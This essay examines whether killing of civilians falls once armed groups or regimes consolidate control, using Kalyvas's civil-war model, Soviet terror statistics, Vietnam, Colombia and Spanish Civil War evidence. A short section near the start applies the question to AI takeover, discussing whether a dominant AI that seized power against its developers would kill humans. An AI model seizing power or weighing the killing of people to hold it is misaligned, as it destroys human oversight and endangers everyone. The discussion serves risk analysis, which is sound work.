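# Whether violence declines once control is consolidated in civil wars and revolutionary regimes

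## What do control, consolidation and violence mean in this question?

Groups that take power by force usually kill civilians as well as enemy soldiers, and they often keep killing civilians after the war ends. Many people expect this killing to decline once the winners' hold on the country is secure. They reason that if rulers kill to break or deter resistance, they have less reason to kill once the population can no longer resist.

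Soviet history is a poor fit for the idea that violence declines once control is consolidated. The Bolsheviks, the party that seized power in Russia in 1917, had won their civil war by about 1922. About fifteen years later, with no rival army in the country, their government began shooting far more people than in the years before. *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years* (Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov, 1993) used newly opened secret police records to count 681,692 people shot in 1937 and 1938, against 1,118 in 1936. Those two years account for about 87 percent of all Soviet death sentences for political crimes between 1930 and 1953, though the two counts do not cover quite the same cases.

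In *Ideology and Terror*, a chapter of *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt reversed this expectation, arguing that totalitarian terror "rules supreme when nobody any longer stands in its way". An ordinary tyrant uses terror against opponents and can stop when none are left, but on Arendt's account a totalitarian movement kills to carry out what it takes to be a law of nature or history, under which certain races or classes are due to disappear. Once one such group is gone, the movement has to find another. That would explain how a massacre could follow a victory, but not why the executions were delayed until 1937 or subsided after 1938.

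Victory takes away a motive for killing, but it may also take away a restraint. In *Concepts*, the first chapter of *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, Stathis Kalyvas (2006) quotes a Mozambican man comparing life under one armed force with life under two. The man explained that a single force can do as it pleases, whereas two must each behave more responsibly because people can turn to the other for protection.

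### The basic terms

Kalyvas defines violence narrowly, as deliberate physical harm to noncombatants, and measures it mainly by killings, which researchers can count more reliably than nonfatal injuries. This measure excludes accidental deaths and deaths from hunger and disease. The omission is large in some of the most important cases, such as the Soviet Union, where the famine of 1932–33 killed millions of people.

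*Territorial control* is how far an armed group can exclude its rivals from a place and reach the people who live there. One practical test is whether troops and officials can move about safely by night as well as by day. Kalyvas (2006) applies this test to governments in *A Theory of Irregular War I*. In parts of the German-occupied Soviet Union, German troops and officials could not do so. A garrison would nominally hold a district, but partisans raided it and took reprisals after dark, so each side had only partial control.

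*Selective violence* targets individuals for what the killers believe they have done. *Indiscriminate violence* targets people for the group they belong to or the place they live in and, as *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, also by Kalyvas, adds, regardless of what they have done individually. Both occurred in the Vietnam War. The Vietcong, the communist insurgents in the south, would pick out a couple of people in a hamlet who they said cooperated with the Americans, and shoot them. *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2012) reports that the forces on the other side bombed and shelled most heavily the hamlets that the Vietcong fully controlled, whoever lived there. Violence is still selective when the killers have the wrong person or an informer has lied to them, as long as they chose the victim for a supposed act.

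*Mass killing* is the intentional killing of very many noncombatants, such as the Indonesian government's slaughter of Communists in the 1960s. Studies differ on how many that is, so a count of mass killings means little without its threshold. Kalyvas distinguishes violence meant to control a population from violence meant to exterminate it, according to whether the targets can save themselves by surrendering. Rebels offered amnesty can do so, but surrender only hastens the deaths of genocide victims. Scholars disagree about whether the Indonesian government was trying to intimidate or to exterminate. The distinction matters here because the expectation that killing falls as control grows concerns killing meant to secure obedience. Control makes extermination easier because the victims can no longer fight or escape.

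A *purge* is the removal, often by killing, of people from the ruling group or its institutions. In 1937–38 Stalin's police imprisoned or shot a large part of the Communist Party's Central Committee, the military high command and the state bureaucracy. Historians call the whole episode the Great Purges, which is a little confusing because the police also arrested enormous numbers of ordinary citizens. A purge and a mass killing happened at the same time, and an explanation of one need not explain the other.

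### Two kinds of consolidation

A regime that has "consolidated power" may be secure against the masses, against the elites who share in ruling them, or both, and a ruler who is safe from one group can still be badly exposed to the other. Svolik (2012), a political scientist who uses game theory to study authoritarian politics, argues that conflicts with these two groups are the basic conflicts every dictator faces. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), reviewing research on how autocrats share power, likewise list threats from regime elites separately from threats by opposition groups.

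*Consolidation of territory* is reached when no armed rival can operate among the population, and *consolidation of rule* when no one inside the ruling group can remove the leader. Ruling groups have achieved both, either one without the other, or neither.

| | No insider can remove the leader | Insiders can still remove the leader |
|---|---|---|
| No armed rival operates among the population | Spain in the mid-1950s, under Franco | The Soviet Union in the mid-1920s, as Lenin's heirs competed for the succession |
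| Armed rivals still operate | Nationalist Spain in 1938, with Franco in command and the civil war unfinished | France in 1793, with revolt in the west and factions fighting for power in Paris |

Franco was the undisputed head of the Nationalist side well before it won the Spanish Civil War in 1939. The Bolsheviks, by contrast, defeated their armed enemies before settling their own leadership. Purges can also happen before military victory. In 1986–88, communist rebels in the Philippines killed hundreds of their own members and supporters because they feared informers, even though the rebels were nowhere near controlling the country. Kalyvas cites this as an example of fear of betrayal becoming excessive.

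The Soviet Union of 1937 is harder to place in the table. It clearly belongs in the top row, but its column depends on whether anyone could still have removed Stalin. That depended on a small circle of people in Moscow, so it can't be determined from a map of the country. It is also possible that nobody could have removed Stalin but he believed someone could. A leader who is safe but feels threatened may kill much as a threatened one would, so evidence of fear has to be distinguished from evidence of danger.

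Neither kind of consolidation removes the danger of foreign invasion. A government that expects a war may look for a *fifth column*, people inside the country whom it suspects would help an attacking enemy. Getty and colleagues mention such suspicions among the Soviet authorities in the late 1930s.

### Why a falling count can mislead

Killings can fall after a victory for reasons other than the winners' new security or restraint.

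People may now obey out of fear where killing was needed before. In Kalyvas's game-theoretic terms, successful terror implies little violence because the violence is "off the equilibrium path". The equilibrium is the settled pattern of behaviour, here obedience, and killing remains only a threat unless somebody breaks that pattern. For example, when a petty thief in Northern Ireland refused an order from the IRA, the republican armed group, to leave the country, the IRA abused him and blamed him for being the first to stand up to it, but if he had left quietly there would have been no violence to count.

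Outward behaviour reveals little about whether a district is contented or terrified. Kalyvas cites an American officer's description of the Vietnamese village of Hiep Hoa, where a rice farmer could find himself at an antigovernment rally at midnight and voting in a local election the next morning. The Vietcong would then report that 90 percent of the villagers backed the revolution, while the village chief reported that more than 95 percent had voted, nearly all for anti-Communists.

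Killing also falls when its targets are dead or have fled. If a regime kills 900 members of a persecuted group of 1,000 in the first year and 90 of the remaining 100 in the second, deaths drop by nine-tenths, yet the risk to each living member is 90 percent in both years. Only a death rate among the people still at risk would show this, and such rates are often missing. Donald Greer's 1935 count of executions in the French Terror, the first statistical study of political violence, did not adjust for population, which Kalyvas regards as its most notable flaw.

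Toward the end of 1977, one of the Argentine military junta's most notorious detention centres was running short of "subversives", and its staff had started telephoning factory managers to ask whether they had any troublemakers. If the managers had all said no, the number of victims would have fallen even though the people running the centre were no less willing to use violence. The calls also suggest that an organisation built for repression may look for new targets when the old ones run out.

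Records do not always separate people who died from people who escaped. In 1930 and 1931, the Soviet state banished 1,802,392 people as "kulaks", its word for supposedly well-to-do peasants. Getty and colleagues found that only 1,317,022 of them were still living at their places of exile at the start of 1932. The missing 485,000 include both people who had died and people who had escaped, but the two totals don't show how many were in each group.

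A count of killings may also be low because a regime imprisons or deports people it would otherwise have shot. In *The scale of Soviet political terror*, written for Memorial, a Russian organisation that documents Soviet repression, Zhemkova estimates that about two million "kulaks" were exiled in the same two years, somewhat more than the archival figure above. Excluding the shootings of 1937–38, death sentences for political crimes between 1930 and 1953 total only about 100,000. Counting only executions would therefore make 1930 and 1931 look fairly mild.

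Exile and other supervision outside custody made up 32.6 percent of the sentences in political-police cases from 1930 to 1936, but only 2.1 percent in 1937–38, when the number of executions jumped. Part of the rise in executions may therefore reflect a harsher penalty for people whom the state would have punished anyway, but arrests also rose steeply, so this cannot explain the whole increase. Many people also died under penalties short of execution. Getty and colleagues report 389,521 deaths in the kulak settlements between 1932 and 1940, and more than a million in the labour camps of the Gulag between 1934 and 1953.

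Finally, a yearly rate can fall while the total keeps growing. By Zhemkova's figures, arrests by the Soviet security police fell by about three-quarters, from 505,256 in 1933 to 131,268 in 1936. But the police arrested some 530,000 people in the three years after 1933, raising the total since 1918 from about 3.0 million to about 3.5 million. The choice of end date also matters, because the police arrested 1.58 million people in 1937 and 1938, after three straight years of decline that could have suggested the regime was settling down.

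Headcounts of prisoners have a related weakness. They measure how many people are held at one moment, and that number can stay steady while a very large number of people pass through. Soviet camps, colonies and prisons held about 2.0 million people on 1 January 1939, but Ellman (2002), citing Getty and colleagues, notes that the Gulag released 5.4 million people between 1934 and 1952.

### Why the question arises for AI

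Some writers on the risks of advanced AI consider a version of the same expectation for an *AI takeover*, in which AI systems acting against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues against the hope that such an AI would let people live because it had no particular reason to go out of its way to kill them. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is less pessimistic. It argues that keeping humans alive would require very little of a *dominant AI*, meaning one that holds power after a takeover, and that killing people to keep power makes more sense for an AI whose dominance is incomplete. It also warns that an AI with no motive to spare people would probably kill them as a by-product of industrial expansion, in which case the killing would stop only because nobody was left. The point about incomplete dominance closely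 resembles Kalyvas's theory of civil wars, in which armed groups do most of their selective killing where their control is strong but still partial.

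## Why would an armed group kill less where its control is complete?

Kalyvas starts from the observation that in an irregular war, one without front lines, nobody can tell by looking who is helping the enemy. An American officer on patrol in an Afghan village said that two out of every ten people there wanted to kill you, and you had to work out which two. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 made any contact with insurgents. Rebels face a similar problem, because the villagers who hide them can also turn them in.

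In his control-collaboration model, killing is a way to influence the civilians caught between armed rivals. An armed group wants their *collaboration*, meaning help such as food, shelter and information, and wants to stop *defection*, meaning giving such help to its rival. Killing some defectors is one way to deter others. On this account, a group does most of its selective killing where it is dominant but not yet secure, because that is the only place where it has both a reason to kill and the information to choose its victims.

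### From control to killing

Civilians mostly help whoever controls the place where they live, whatever their private sympathies. Nicaragua is close to a natural experiment, because the Sandinistas, a left-wing movement, fought there first as rebels and then as the government. In the 1970s, the Sandinistas had support in the mountains while the government held the towns. In the 1980s, the Sandinistas held the towns, and many of the same mountain areas backed the contras, the rebels fighting the Sandinista government.

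An armed group that could keep reliable troops in every village could get obedience without much killing, but hardly any group has enough of them. In one part of the occupied Soviet Union, the Germans had fewer than 1,700 security troops to cover 43,000 square miles, or roughly one man for each village or collective farm. Groups use killing partly as a substitute for soldiers they don't have, which is the simplest reason to expect less of it once the soldiers arrive.

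Killing deters defection only if people believe they will be safe if they don't defect. So the group has to pick its victims, and it needs names to do that. It can torture prisoners or study captured documents, but Kalyvas argues that the most effective method is to get civilians to talk. *Denunciation* is a civilian's report to an armed group that someone is helping its rival. Some denouncers act from political loyalty and others from private spite, so many of the names are wrong. Kalyvas thinks the method can still work as long as people believe the group has some reason for choosing its victims. A British intelligence report of 1921 concluded that all but one of the people the IRA had killed as informers had told the British nothing, yet the British recognised that the IRA's war on informers was highly effective.

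Informing on a neighbour is dangerous because secrets are hard to keep in a village. The victim's relatives may work out who talked and report that person to the other side, which Kalyvas calls counterdenunciation. One Greek villager told Kalyvas that he had never denounced the leftists who caused his uncle's death because "there were partisans roaming around the village."

Kalyvas models denunciation as a game between two villagers, each attached to a different side. A villager who gets a local enemy killed gains *x*. Retaliation happens with probability *q* and means death, so the loss from it, *y*, is larger than *x*. Denouncing is worthwhile when *x* is at least *q* times *y*. In his simulation *x* is 33 and *y* is 100, so a villager informs only if the chance of retaliation is no more than about one in three. That chance depends on control, since a group that keeps its rival out of the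 village can protect its informants.

Greater control therefore tends to increase killing, because more people dare to inform on others to the armed group, but it also tends to reduce killing, because fewer people do anything that would get them reported.

### The five zones

Kalyvas divides a country at war into five zones, from full government control to full insurgent control, and makes the following predictions.

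| Zone | Who controls it | Selective killing | Indiscriminate killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The government, fully | Very little by either side | By insurgents, if anyone |
| 2 | The government, mostly | Mainly by the government | Some by insurgents, but less likely than in zone 1 |
| 3 | Both sides equally | Very little by either side | Unlikely |
| 4 | The insurgents, mostly | Mainly by insurgents | Some by the government, but less likely than in zone 5 |
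| 5 | The insurgents, fully | Very little by either side | By the government, if anyone |

Where the government has full control, almost nobody helps the insurgents, because the authorities would very probably find out. Kalyvas remarks that only martyrs defect in such places. Denouncing a neighbour is also safest there, but the government knows that defectors are rare, so it assumes that most accusations are false and doesn't act on them. After a while people stop making them. The prediction covers only killing meant to stop defection, so the government may still imprison people and punish ordinary criminals. The insurgents have no informers there, so any killing they do is likely to be indiscriminate, such as bombing a city street.

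Where the government is dominant but insurgents can still get in, committed sympathisers risk helping them, and other villagers feel safe enough to report those who do. The government then has both a reason to kill and the names of suspects, so it does most of the selective killing. The insurgents have few informers, so any killing they do is more likely to be indiscriminate.

The predictions are the same for areas that insurgents dominate, with the two sides' roles switched. Insurgents are expected to kill selectively where their control is strong but incomplete, and to kill little where it is complete. The government has few informers in either kind of place, and it is most likely to bomb or shell indiscriminately where it cannot enter at all.

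Kalyvas makes the surprising prediction that neither side will do much selective killing in evenly contested areas, even though both have many defectors they want to kill. Neither side can protect an informer, so a villager who names a neighbour has good reason to expect the neighbour's family to do the same in return. Out of fear of retaliation, people go on helping both sides but don't supply names, a standoff that Kalyvas compares to mutually assured destruction between nuclear powers. Killing indiscriminately would be a poor alternative, since the survivors could easily defect to the rival nearby.

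Other theories predict the opposite. If armed groups kill because they feel insecure, they should kill most where they are least secure. Kalyvas answers that a selective killing requires both a group that wants someone dead and a civilian willing to provide the name, and that civilians in contested areas are unwilling. I think this is a good answer, but the game proves it only if Kalyvas assumes that, when the two sides are equal, the risk of retaliation outweighs the satisfaction of getting rid of an enemy. If hatred were strong enough, the two villagers would denounce each other and the contested areas could be very violent.

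### An illustration with numbers

An invented example shows how selective killing can peak between no control and complete control. Let *c* be one group's control of a district, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and let the number of defectors be 1 − *c*, as a share of the most the group could face. Suppose that nobody denounces defectors until *c* passes 0.5, where the two sides are equal. The share of defectors whom neighbours denounce then rises linearly to 1 at *c* = 0.75 and stays there. If the group kills every defector whose name it receives, selective killing equals the number of defectors times the share denounced.

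| Control (*c*) | Defectors | Share denounced | Selective killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A group that starts level with its rival and ends with complete control kills more and more until *c* reaches 0.75, and then kills less. Anyone who started counting at 0.75 would see only the decline.

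Once control reaches 0.75, the group kills every defector, so deaths fall only because fewer people defect.

The exact figures depend on the inputs. If villagers were more frightened, so that nobody denounced below 0.7 and everyone did from 0.9, killing would peak at 0.85 rather than 0.75 and reach only about 0.11. The general shape depends less on the inputs, because killing has to be zero both where nobody denounces and where nobody defects. The rival's control of the same district is 1 − *c*, so by the same rule and with the original inputs, its killing peaks when *c* is 0.25. There is then one peak on each side of the contested middle, as in Kalyvas's zones.

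### Why indiscriminate killing backfires

An armed group that lacks the names of its opponents can hold back, or it can kill people at random or burn the nearest village in the hope of frightening everyone else into obedience. Kalyvas argues that such indiscriminate violence usually backfires in a civil war, because obeying no longer keeps people safe. A German report described how the average person in the occupied Soviet Union saw the choice. Someone who stayed with the Germans would be shot by the Bolsheviks if they came back, and sooner or later by the Germans if they didn't, but someone who joined the partisans would probably survive.

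Reprisals also tend to hit the wrong people. A Greek villager recalled a German raid that caught the men who had no connection with the partisans. The men who did usually slept outside the village, while the others had seen no reason to hide. Survivors may be angry enough to take risks they would otherwise have avoided, although Kalyvas notes that anger leads to armed resistance only where there is an organisation to join.

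This argument depends on civilians having a rival side to turn to. Kalyvas assumes that civilians side with whoever best guarantees their safety. Indiscriminate killing by the government therefore drives them to the insurgents only if the insurgents can protect them. Otherwise, civilians give in to the government whether it kills selectively or not.

Kalyvas gives an example from northern Greece of indiscriminate killing that worked. In October 1941, after a small new partisan group had killed some German soldiers, the German army took revenge by burning the villages of Ano Kerdilia and Kato Kerdilia and shooting every man and boy living there, 207 in all. Men from the surrounding villages then formed militias to keep the partisans out, and handed a few of them over to the Germans. Resistance in the area faded that winter. A woman whose uncle led the partisan group, and whose father was among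 the dead, told Kalyvas that the Kerdilia villagers would have skinned her uncle alive if they had found him. By 1943–44 the Greek partisans were strong enough to protect civilians and to kill selectively themselves, and German reprisals no longer suppressed resistance.

The comparison is persuasive, but Kalyvas calls the general claim a conjecture. Researchers lacked controlled comparisons of outcomes with and without indiscriminate violence, and a few detailed studies found that such violence had worked better than people generally thought.

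Armies keep using indiscriminate violence even though it so often fails. *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* explains this mainly by the fact that finding the right person takes informers and officials, while burning a village doesn't. Kalyvas expects most groups to learn from their failures and become more selective as a war goes on. After reprisals killed more than 1,300 Greek villagers in December 1943, German commanders received orders to try to seize the actual perpetrators first and resort to reprisals only if that failed, though they never fully complied.

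Indiscriminate killing is risky for an armed group because it can drive civilians to a rival, but a decisive victory removes the rival. Kalyvas himself allows that random violence "may work for a dictator". Complete control therefore removes both the main reason to kill and the main risk in killing the wrong people. The model predicts little killing because the reason is gone, but if the rulers find another reason, that risk will no longer deter them.

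### A model in which groups can choose to fight

Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025), in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*, a discussion paper from Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, derive a similar pattern without the quarrelling neighbours. They consider only an armed group and a civilian who might defect, and they assume that the group's chance of identifying the real defector is equal to its control, *c*. A civilian who defects safely gains *r*, and one whom the group kills loses 1. A successful defection costs the group *s*. Killing an innocent person by mistake costs it a further *k* in lost reputation and support. (They call this penalty *c*, but that letter already stands for control here.)

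A civilian who defects faces a chance *c* of death and a chance 1 − *c* of gaining *r*. If the group is sure to kill its suspect, defecting is worthwhile only while *c* is no higher than *r*/(1 + *r*). When the group learns that someone has defected, it can kill its suspect or let the suspect go. Killing is worthwhile for the group only when *c* is above *k*/(*s* + *k*), because below that level it would kill the wrong person too often. Killing therefore happens only between these two levels of control, and only if *k* is smaller than *s* times *r*.

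With *r* = 1, *s* = 0.5 and *k* = 0.2, which are again invented values, the group kills when *c* is above about 0.29 and no higher than 0.5. Below that range, people defect and the group lets its suspects go. Above it, nobody defects because the group would kill anyone it caught. These figures can't be matched to Kalyvas's five zones because setting the chance of identification equal to control is a simplification.

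If a group loses almost nothing by killing innocent people, *k* is close to zero and so is the lower limit, so the group will kill even where it is mostly guessing.

Kikuta and colleagues designed this part of their model to reproduce Kalyvas's findings, so the agreement isn't independent evidence for him. But the model does show that the pattern doesn't depend on counterdenunciation. In the model, defection continues through weak and intermediate control and then stops abruptly once the threat of death is strong enough, whereas in the illustration above it falls steadily as control grows.

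Kalyvas takes control as given, largely by military strength. Kikuta and colleagues' main addition is to let the armed groups decide how much control each will have. Groups often share a place by agreement, spoken or not. In the Vietnamese village of Binh Nghia, a government militia ruled by day and the Vietcong collected taxes at night. Sharing spares both sides a battle, but it leaves each with only partial control, and killing civilians then becomes useful. Kikuta and colleagues call this a "cost of peace". A group that expects to do better by fighting will attack its rival instead, so an even military balance may lead to a battle between armies rather than to the killing of civilians.

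Efforts to reduce one kind of violence could therefore increase the other. Sanctions for killing civilians might lead groups to fight more battles, and a ceasefire might leave them freer to kill civilians.

If groups settle for shared control mainly in places where killing civilians works well, those places will see more killing partly for that reason. A test of Kalyvas's theory that simply compares places would then exaggerate the effect of shared control on killing.

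The model is less informative about what happens after a victory because it assumes that whoever wins a battle gets complete control at once. It leaves out any period in which the winner holds a place but hasn't yet secured it, when, by Kalyvas's reasoning, selective killing should be at its worst.

### What the peace depends on

The model's prediction of little killing under full control depends less on its assumption that information comes from civilians than on its other assumptions. Kalyvas lists this among the assumptions that later research gives reason to relax, since armed groups can also get names from captured or defecting fighters. A group with such sources could kill selectively in contested areas even if every villager kept quiet. Under full control, these sources would make little difference because civilians there aren't defecting, and better information about them gives the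 group no reason to kill them.

The assumption that civilians can switch sides matters more. Kalyvas limits his theory to wars in which at least two sides use violence and at least one of them intends to govern the people it attacks. When only one side uses violence, he calls it state terror if that side wants to govern its victims, and genocide or mass deportation if it doesn't.

Full control of one district during a war differs from victory because the rival is still fighting elsewhere, so people might flee to the rival, or the rival might return. Kalyvas's model predicts little violence in such a district, but he did not design it to forecast how a regime will behave after winning the whole country. He describes the logic of state terror as "fundamentally at odds with" that of violence in civil war.

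The peace also lasts only while civilians believe that the group is still able and willing to punish defection. In the model of Kikuta and colleagues, suppose that *r* is 1 and the group's control is 0.9. A civilian who defects has a 90 percent chance of death and a 10 percent chance of gaining 1, for an expected loss of 0.8. If everyone knew that the group would never kill, the same civilian would gain 1 for certain and would defect, even though the group's control was still 0.9.

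Kalyvas also assumes that civilians expect the present level of control to last. If they expected the other side to return within months, some might start helping it early, and even a group with full control would have defectors to punish.

The argument so far also assumes that the group wants civilians to obey it. If it doesn't, the reasoning about names, informers and threats doesn't apply, and Kalyvas's model makes no prediction at any level of control. He excludes the massacres that Poles and Ukrainians carried out against each other's villages in 1943–44 because the villagers' compliance was not the aim.

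## Do killings in civil wars follow that pattern?

Killings mostly followed the pattern in Greece and Vietnam, where Kalyvas tested the model himself, but later researchers found exceptions. In some wars, the stronger side killed selectively in places its rival ruled, where, according to the model, it should not have known whom to target. In others, armed groups killed many people in places they already held securely, which is a more serious problem for the idea that killing declines as control grows.

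### Greece and Vietnam

*Empirics II*, a chapter of Kalyvas's 2006 book, describes his main test, a study of the Argolid region of southern Greece during the civil war of 1943 to 1949, which began under German occupation. He reconstructed the war in every village from interviews, court archives and published histories. *The Dynamics of Violence in Civil War*, his summary of later research for the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation, puts the number of villages at about seventy. The villages were ethnically alike, so ethnic hatred can't explain why some saw more killing than others.

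The results broadly supported the theory. A member of a local rebel committee confirmed the part about denunciation, recalling that the committees directed the partisans and that any arrest meant a committee had denounced someone.

According to a review of the book in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, the theory made a handful of wrong predictions. Some villages stayed peaceful when the theory predicted killing. Kalyvas suggests that where villagers had held back from violence at a tense moment, their neighbours later showed the same restraint in return, even once denouncing people made sense. Other villages were bloodier than predicted, perhaps because people wanted revenge. They usually took it when retaliation was unlikely. This fits poorly with the prediction of peace under full control, because retaliation is least likely where one side has shut the other out.

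A weakness of the Greek test is that Kalyvas had to judge decades later who had controlled each village, using the same kinds of sources he used to learn about the killings. A witness who remembered many deaths might also have remembered the village as less firmly held than it was.

The evidence from Vietnam largely avoids this problem, because the US military rated the hamlets during the war for its own purposes. Its Hamlet Evaluation System graded "pacification" in hamlets across South Vietnam every month. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher 2009) uses these ratings to compare control with violence. The Vietcong's selective killings happened mainly in hamlets where their control was predominant but not full. Such killings were much less common in hamlets that the Vietcong fully controlled, in contested hamlets and in government-controlled hamlets. The most contested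 hamlets had fairly few of them, as predicted, though most people would have expected otherwise.

Selective killing could still claim many lives. Tufts University's *Vietnam*, a page on wartime atrocities, cites Kalyvas and Kocher's figure of 36,725 people assassinated by the Vietcong.

The Vietnamese data also have gaps. *clean-kocher.R* (2024), a script that tidies the study's data, lists a variable for whether the Vietcong used selective violence in a hamlet in a given month, but none for how many people they killed, so a hamlet with one victim would look the same as a hamlet with ten. More seriously, the Americans and their allies had the least access to the hamlets that the Vietcong fully controlled, and may have missed killings there. That would produce a false decline where the theory predicts a real one. The finding that contested hamlets were less violent than those under partial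 Vietcong control is more reliable, because government forces could at least enter contested hamlets.

### Killing where the rival is in control

Kalyvas and Kocher's finding about selective killing concerns the Vietcong, and the South Vietnamese government seems to have behaved differently. According to Kalyvas, Rex Douglass used an extended version of the hamlet ratings in an unpublished 2012 paper and found that the government's selective violence fell disproportionately on contested areas and areas partly under rebel control. Under the model, villagers there should have been too frightened of the Vietcong to talk to the government.

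Douglass's explanation links selective and indiscriminate violence, which Kalyvas treats as alternatives. If a government can credibly threaten to strike a village at random, the villagers have a reason to hand over names, since doing so may spare everyone else. Communities that supplied more information did suffer more selective violence and less indiscriminate violence.

The records of the Phoenix Program, which coordinated the campaign against the Vietcong's civilian members and supporters, illustrate how a powerful army gets names from defectors. Douglass (2015), in *Understanding Civil War Violence through Military Intelligence*, analysed the program's database of 73,712 suspects from July 1970 to December 1972. One of them, To Van Xiem, was a party official in the south of the country who gave himself up in March 1971, citing hardship, short rations and the government's almost total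 control of the province. The security forces had never heard of him, but his interrogation produced a 30-page report with the names and details of 52 other people.

Defectors can identify people even in places that the government doesn't control, so control in one district can make killing possible in another.

A study of killings alone would miss most of the cases that the program counted as successes. The database records 15,438 suspects killed, 22,215 captured and 12,103 who defected, so killings made up only 31 percent of these cases.

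Bhavnani, Miodownik and Choi found something similar in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians from 1987 to 2005. Kalyvas reports that their results largely fitted his model. But Israel was more likely to use selective violence in areas largely under Palestinian control than in areas where its own control was incomplete. There was a moderate amount in areas of mixed control, most of it by Israel. The researchers attributed this to the huge difference in power between the two sides and the split between the rival Palestinian factions Fatah and Hamas. Kalyvas's original model assumes that the armed groups are roughly comparable in strength.

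Kalyvas accepts the point and adds reasons why information might travel further than his model allows. In a long war, or one in which territory often changes hands, each side may already know a great deal about people in areas the other side controls. Information may also be easier to gather in cities.

These findings change the model's prediction more where a group is weak than where it is strong. If the army in the earlier numerical illustration could name and reach every defector everywhere, killing would equal the number of defectors and fall steadily from 1 to 0 as control rose from 0 to 1. The peak at 0.75 would disappear and contested areas would no longer be peaceful, but killing would still fall to zero under full control.

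### Killing where control is complete

Barrancabermeja is an oil-refining city on the Magdalena river in Colombia. Left-wing guerrillas held several of its neighbourhoods until right-wing paramilitaries drove them out. *Disorder and Everyday Life in Barrancabermeja* dates the paramilitary takeover to 1998–2003 and reports that the state's security forces actively consented to it. *Urban Irregular Warfare and Violence Against Civilians* (Vargas 2009) used the city to test Kalyvas's model.

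The evidence fit part of the model well. According to Kalyvas's summary, violence in the city gradually shifted from indiscriminate to selective, especially violence by the paramilitaries. But the paramilitaries also killed selectively in neighbourhoods that the guerrillas nearly controlled, which the model doesn't predict. They could do this because most of their intelligence came from guerrilla defectors.

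The most relevant surprise is that the paramilitaries killed so many people in neighbourhoods they already controlled. Vargas links this killing to smuggling stolen petrol, running a protection racket, enforcing new codes of good conduct, and "social cleansing", the killing of people an armed group considers undesirable. None of this had much to do with stopping residents from helping the guerrillas. The paramilitaries killed to protect the business and enforce the rules that came with control.

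The guerrillas committed relatively few selective killings but relied more on kidnapping and taking people's property, so a count of deaths understates the harm they did.

The kind of group in control may matter too. Kalyvas summarises Jeremy Weinstein's argument that rebel groups with plenty of resources attract recruits who want quick rewards and who abuse civilians whether or not their leaders find it useful. Poorer groups have to rely on recruits who believe in the cause and treat civilians better. Humphreys and Weinstein found support for a version of this argument in Sierra Leone. If it is right, full control would do little to restrain opportunists, since they weren't killing to prevent defection.

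Spain is the clearest wartime case against a simple link between secure control and safety. The Spanish Civil War of 1936–39 was a conventional war with front lines, and each side had overwhelming control of its own territory except very close to the front. Villagers could do little to help a distant enemy army. Yet Franco's side intentionally killed roughly 84,000 civilians and the left roughly 38,000, for a total of about 122,000.

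In *Rivalry and Revenge* (2017), the political scientist Laia Balcells begins with La Cerdanya, a district of Catalonia on the French border. Anarchist militiamen under a single leader patrolled it between July 1936 and May 1937. There was no fighting in the district, and Franco's forces were not there. The militiamen executed more than 30 people in Puigcerdà, the county town, and three in Bellver, the second-largest village. They killed four of the 200 inhabitants of Das, but nobody in Llívia, a nearby village of similar size.

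Balcells explains these differences by local politics. The militiamen saw committed right-wingers as potential helpers of the enemy, but depended on local people to identify them, or at least not to hide them. Local left-wing leaders had most to gain from the killings where left and right were evenly matched, because removing some opponents could decide who ran the town after the war. The left had no need to kill where it had a big majority, and where it was a small minority, a few deaths would not change who ran the town. In Puigcerdà, which the left had won narrowly in the election of February 1936, members of the local council arrested some of the victims. In Bellver, where the left was dominant, the local authorities resisted the militia.

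In an earlier article with the same main title, Balcells (2010) tests this explanation on Catalonia's 1,062 municipalities. The left executed an average of 7.5 people in each, or about 8,000 in total. Balcells measures how evenly matched the two camps were as 1 minus the square of the gap between their 1936 vote shares. An even split scores 1, a 70–30 split scores 0.84, and a unanimous vote scores 0.

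The main regressions cover the 870 municipalities with complete data and allow for population, trade union membership and geography. In the best-fitting version, a municipality with an even vote had about 25 percent more killings by the left than one with a 70–30 vote. The effect is real but fairly modest, and most of the difference between Puigcerdà and Bellver is due to other causes.

Parity didn't predict whether the left killed anyone. In many places the only victim was the priest. Balcells cites a historian who describes killing the priest as a kind of revolutionary obligation, which local revolutionaries met even when they spared rich people and other right-wingers. These killings may also have been partly calculated, since Aguilar and colleagues (2024) found that clergy were more likely to be killed in municipalities where they could have mobilised more people against the Republic.

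Once Franco's forces had conquered Catalonia, they killed more people in the places where the left had killed more. Each additional execution by the left went with about 2 percent more executions by the right. The effect of the prewar vote shrank, with a 70–30 municipality and an even one now differing by about 17 percent. Balcells takes this as evidence of revenge. Among municipalities with a very even vote, the right executed an average of 0.5 people where the left had killed at most one, and 6.6 where the left had killed four or more. That last comparison exaggerates the effect, because it doesn't adjust for population and larger towns would tend to have more victims of both sides. The regressions do adjust for it. (The figures for the right include executions after the war, which Balcells could not separate out.)

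The killings in Spain undermine the broad belief that people are safe once a single armed group has firm control of the place where they live. In Catalonia, the left's militias killed thousands of people for what they might do later, even though the left had no armed rival nearby and a year or more might pass before one arrived. Kalyvas built his model for irregular wars, so the Spanish case doesn't refute it.

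A defender of that belief could say that the left was not really secure, since the right might still win the war. Insecurity does seem to have mattered, because municipalities near the front had roughly 30 percent more killings by the left than others did. But people were also killed far from the front, and those deaths varied with the result of an election held before the war.

Loss of state authority may have made the killing in Republican territory worse, but it can't be the whole explanation. A defender could also say that the Republic had control only in the sense that its enemies were absent, because state authority collapsed in much of its territory after the coup that started the war, and the militias could do as they liked. Balcells answers that the left killed 4,634 people in the Valencia region, where state structures survived, and that Franco's army killed civilians in its own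 territory too, although it was well organised and disciplined.

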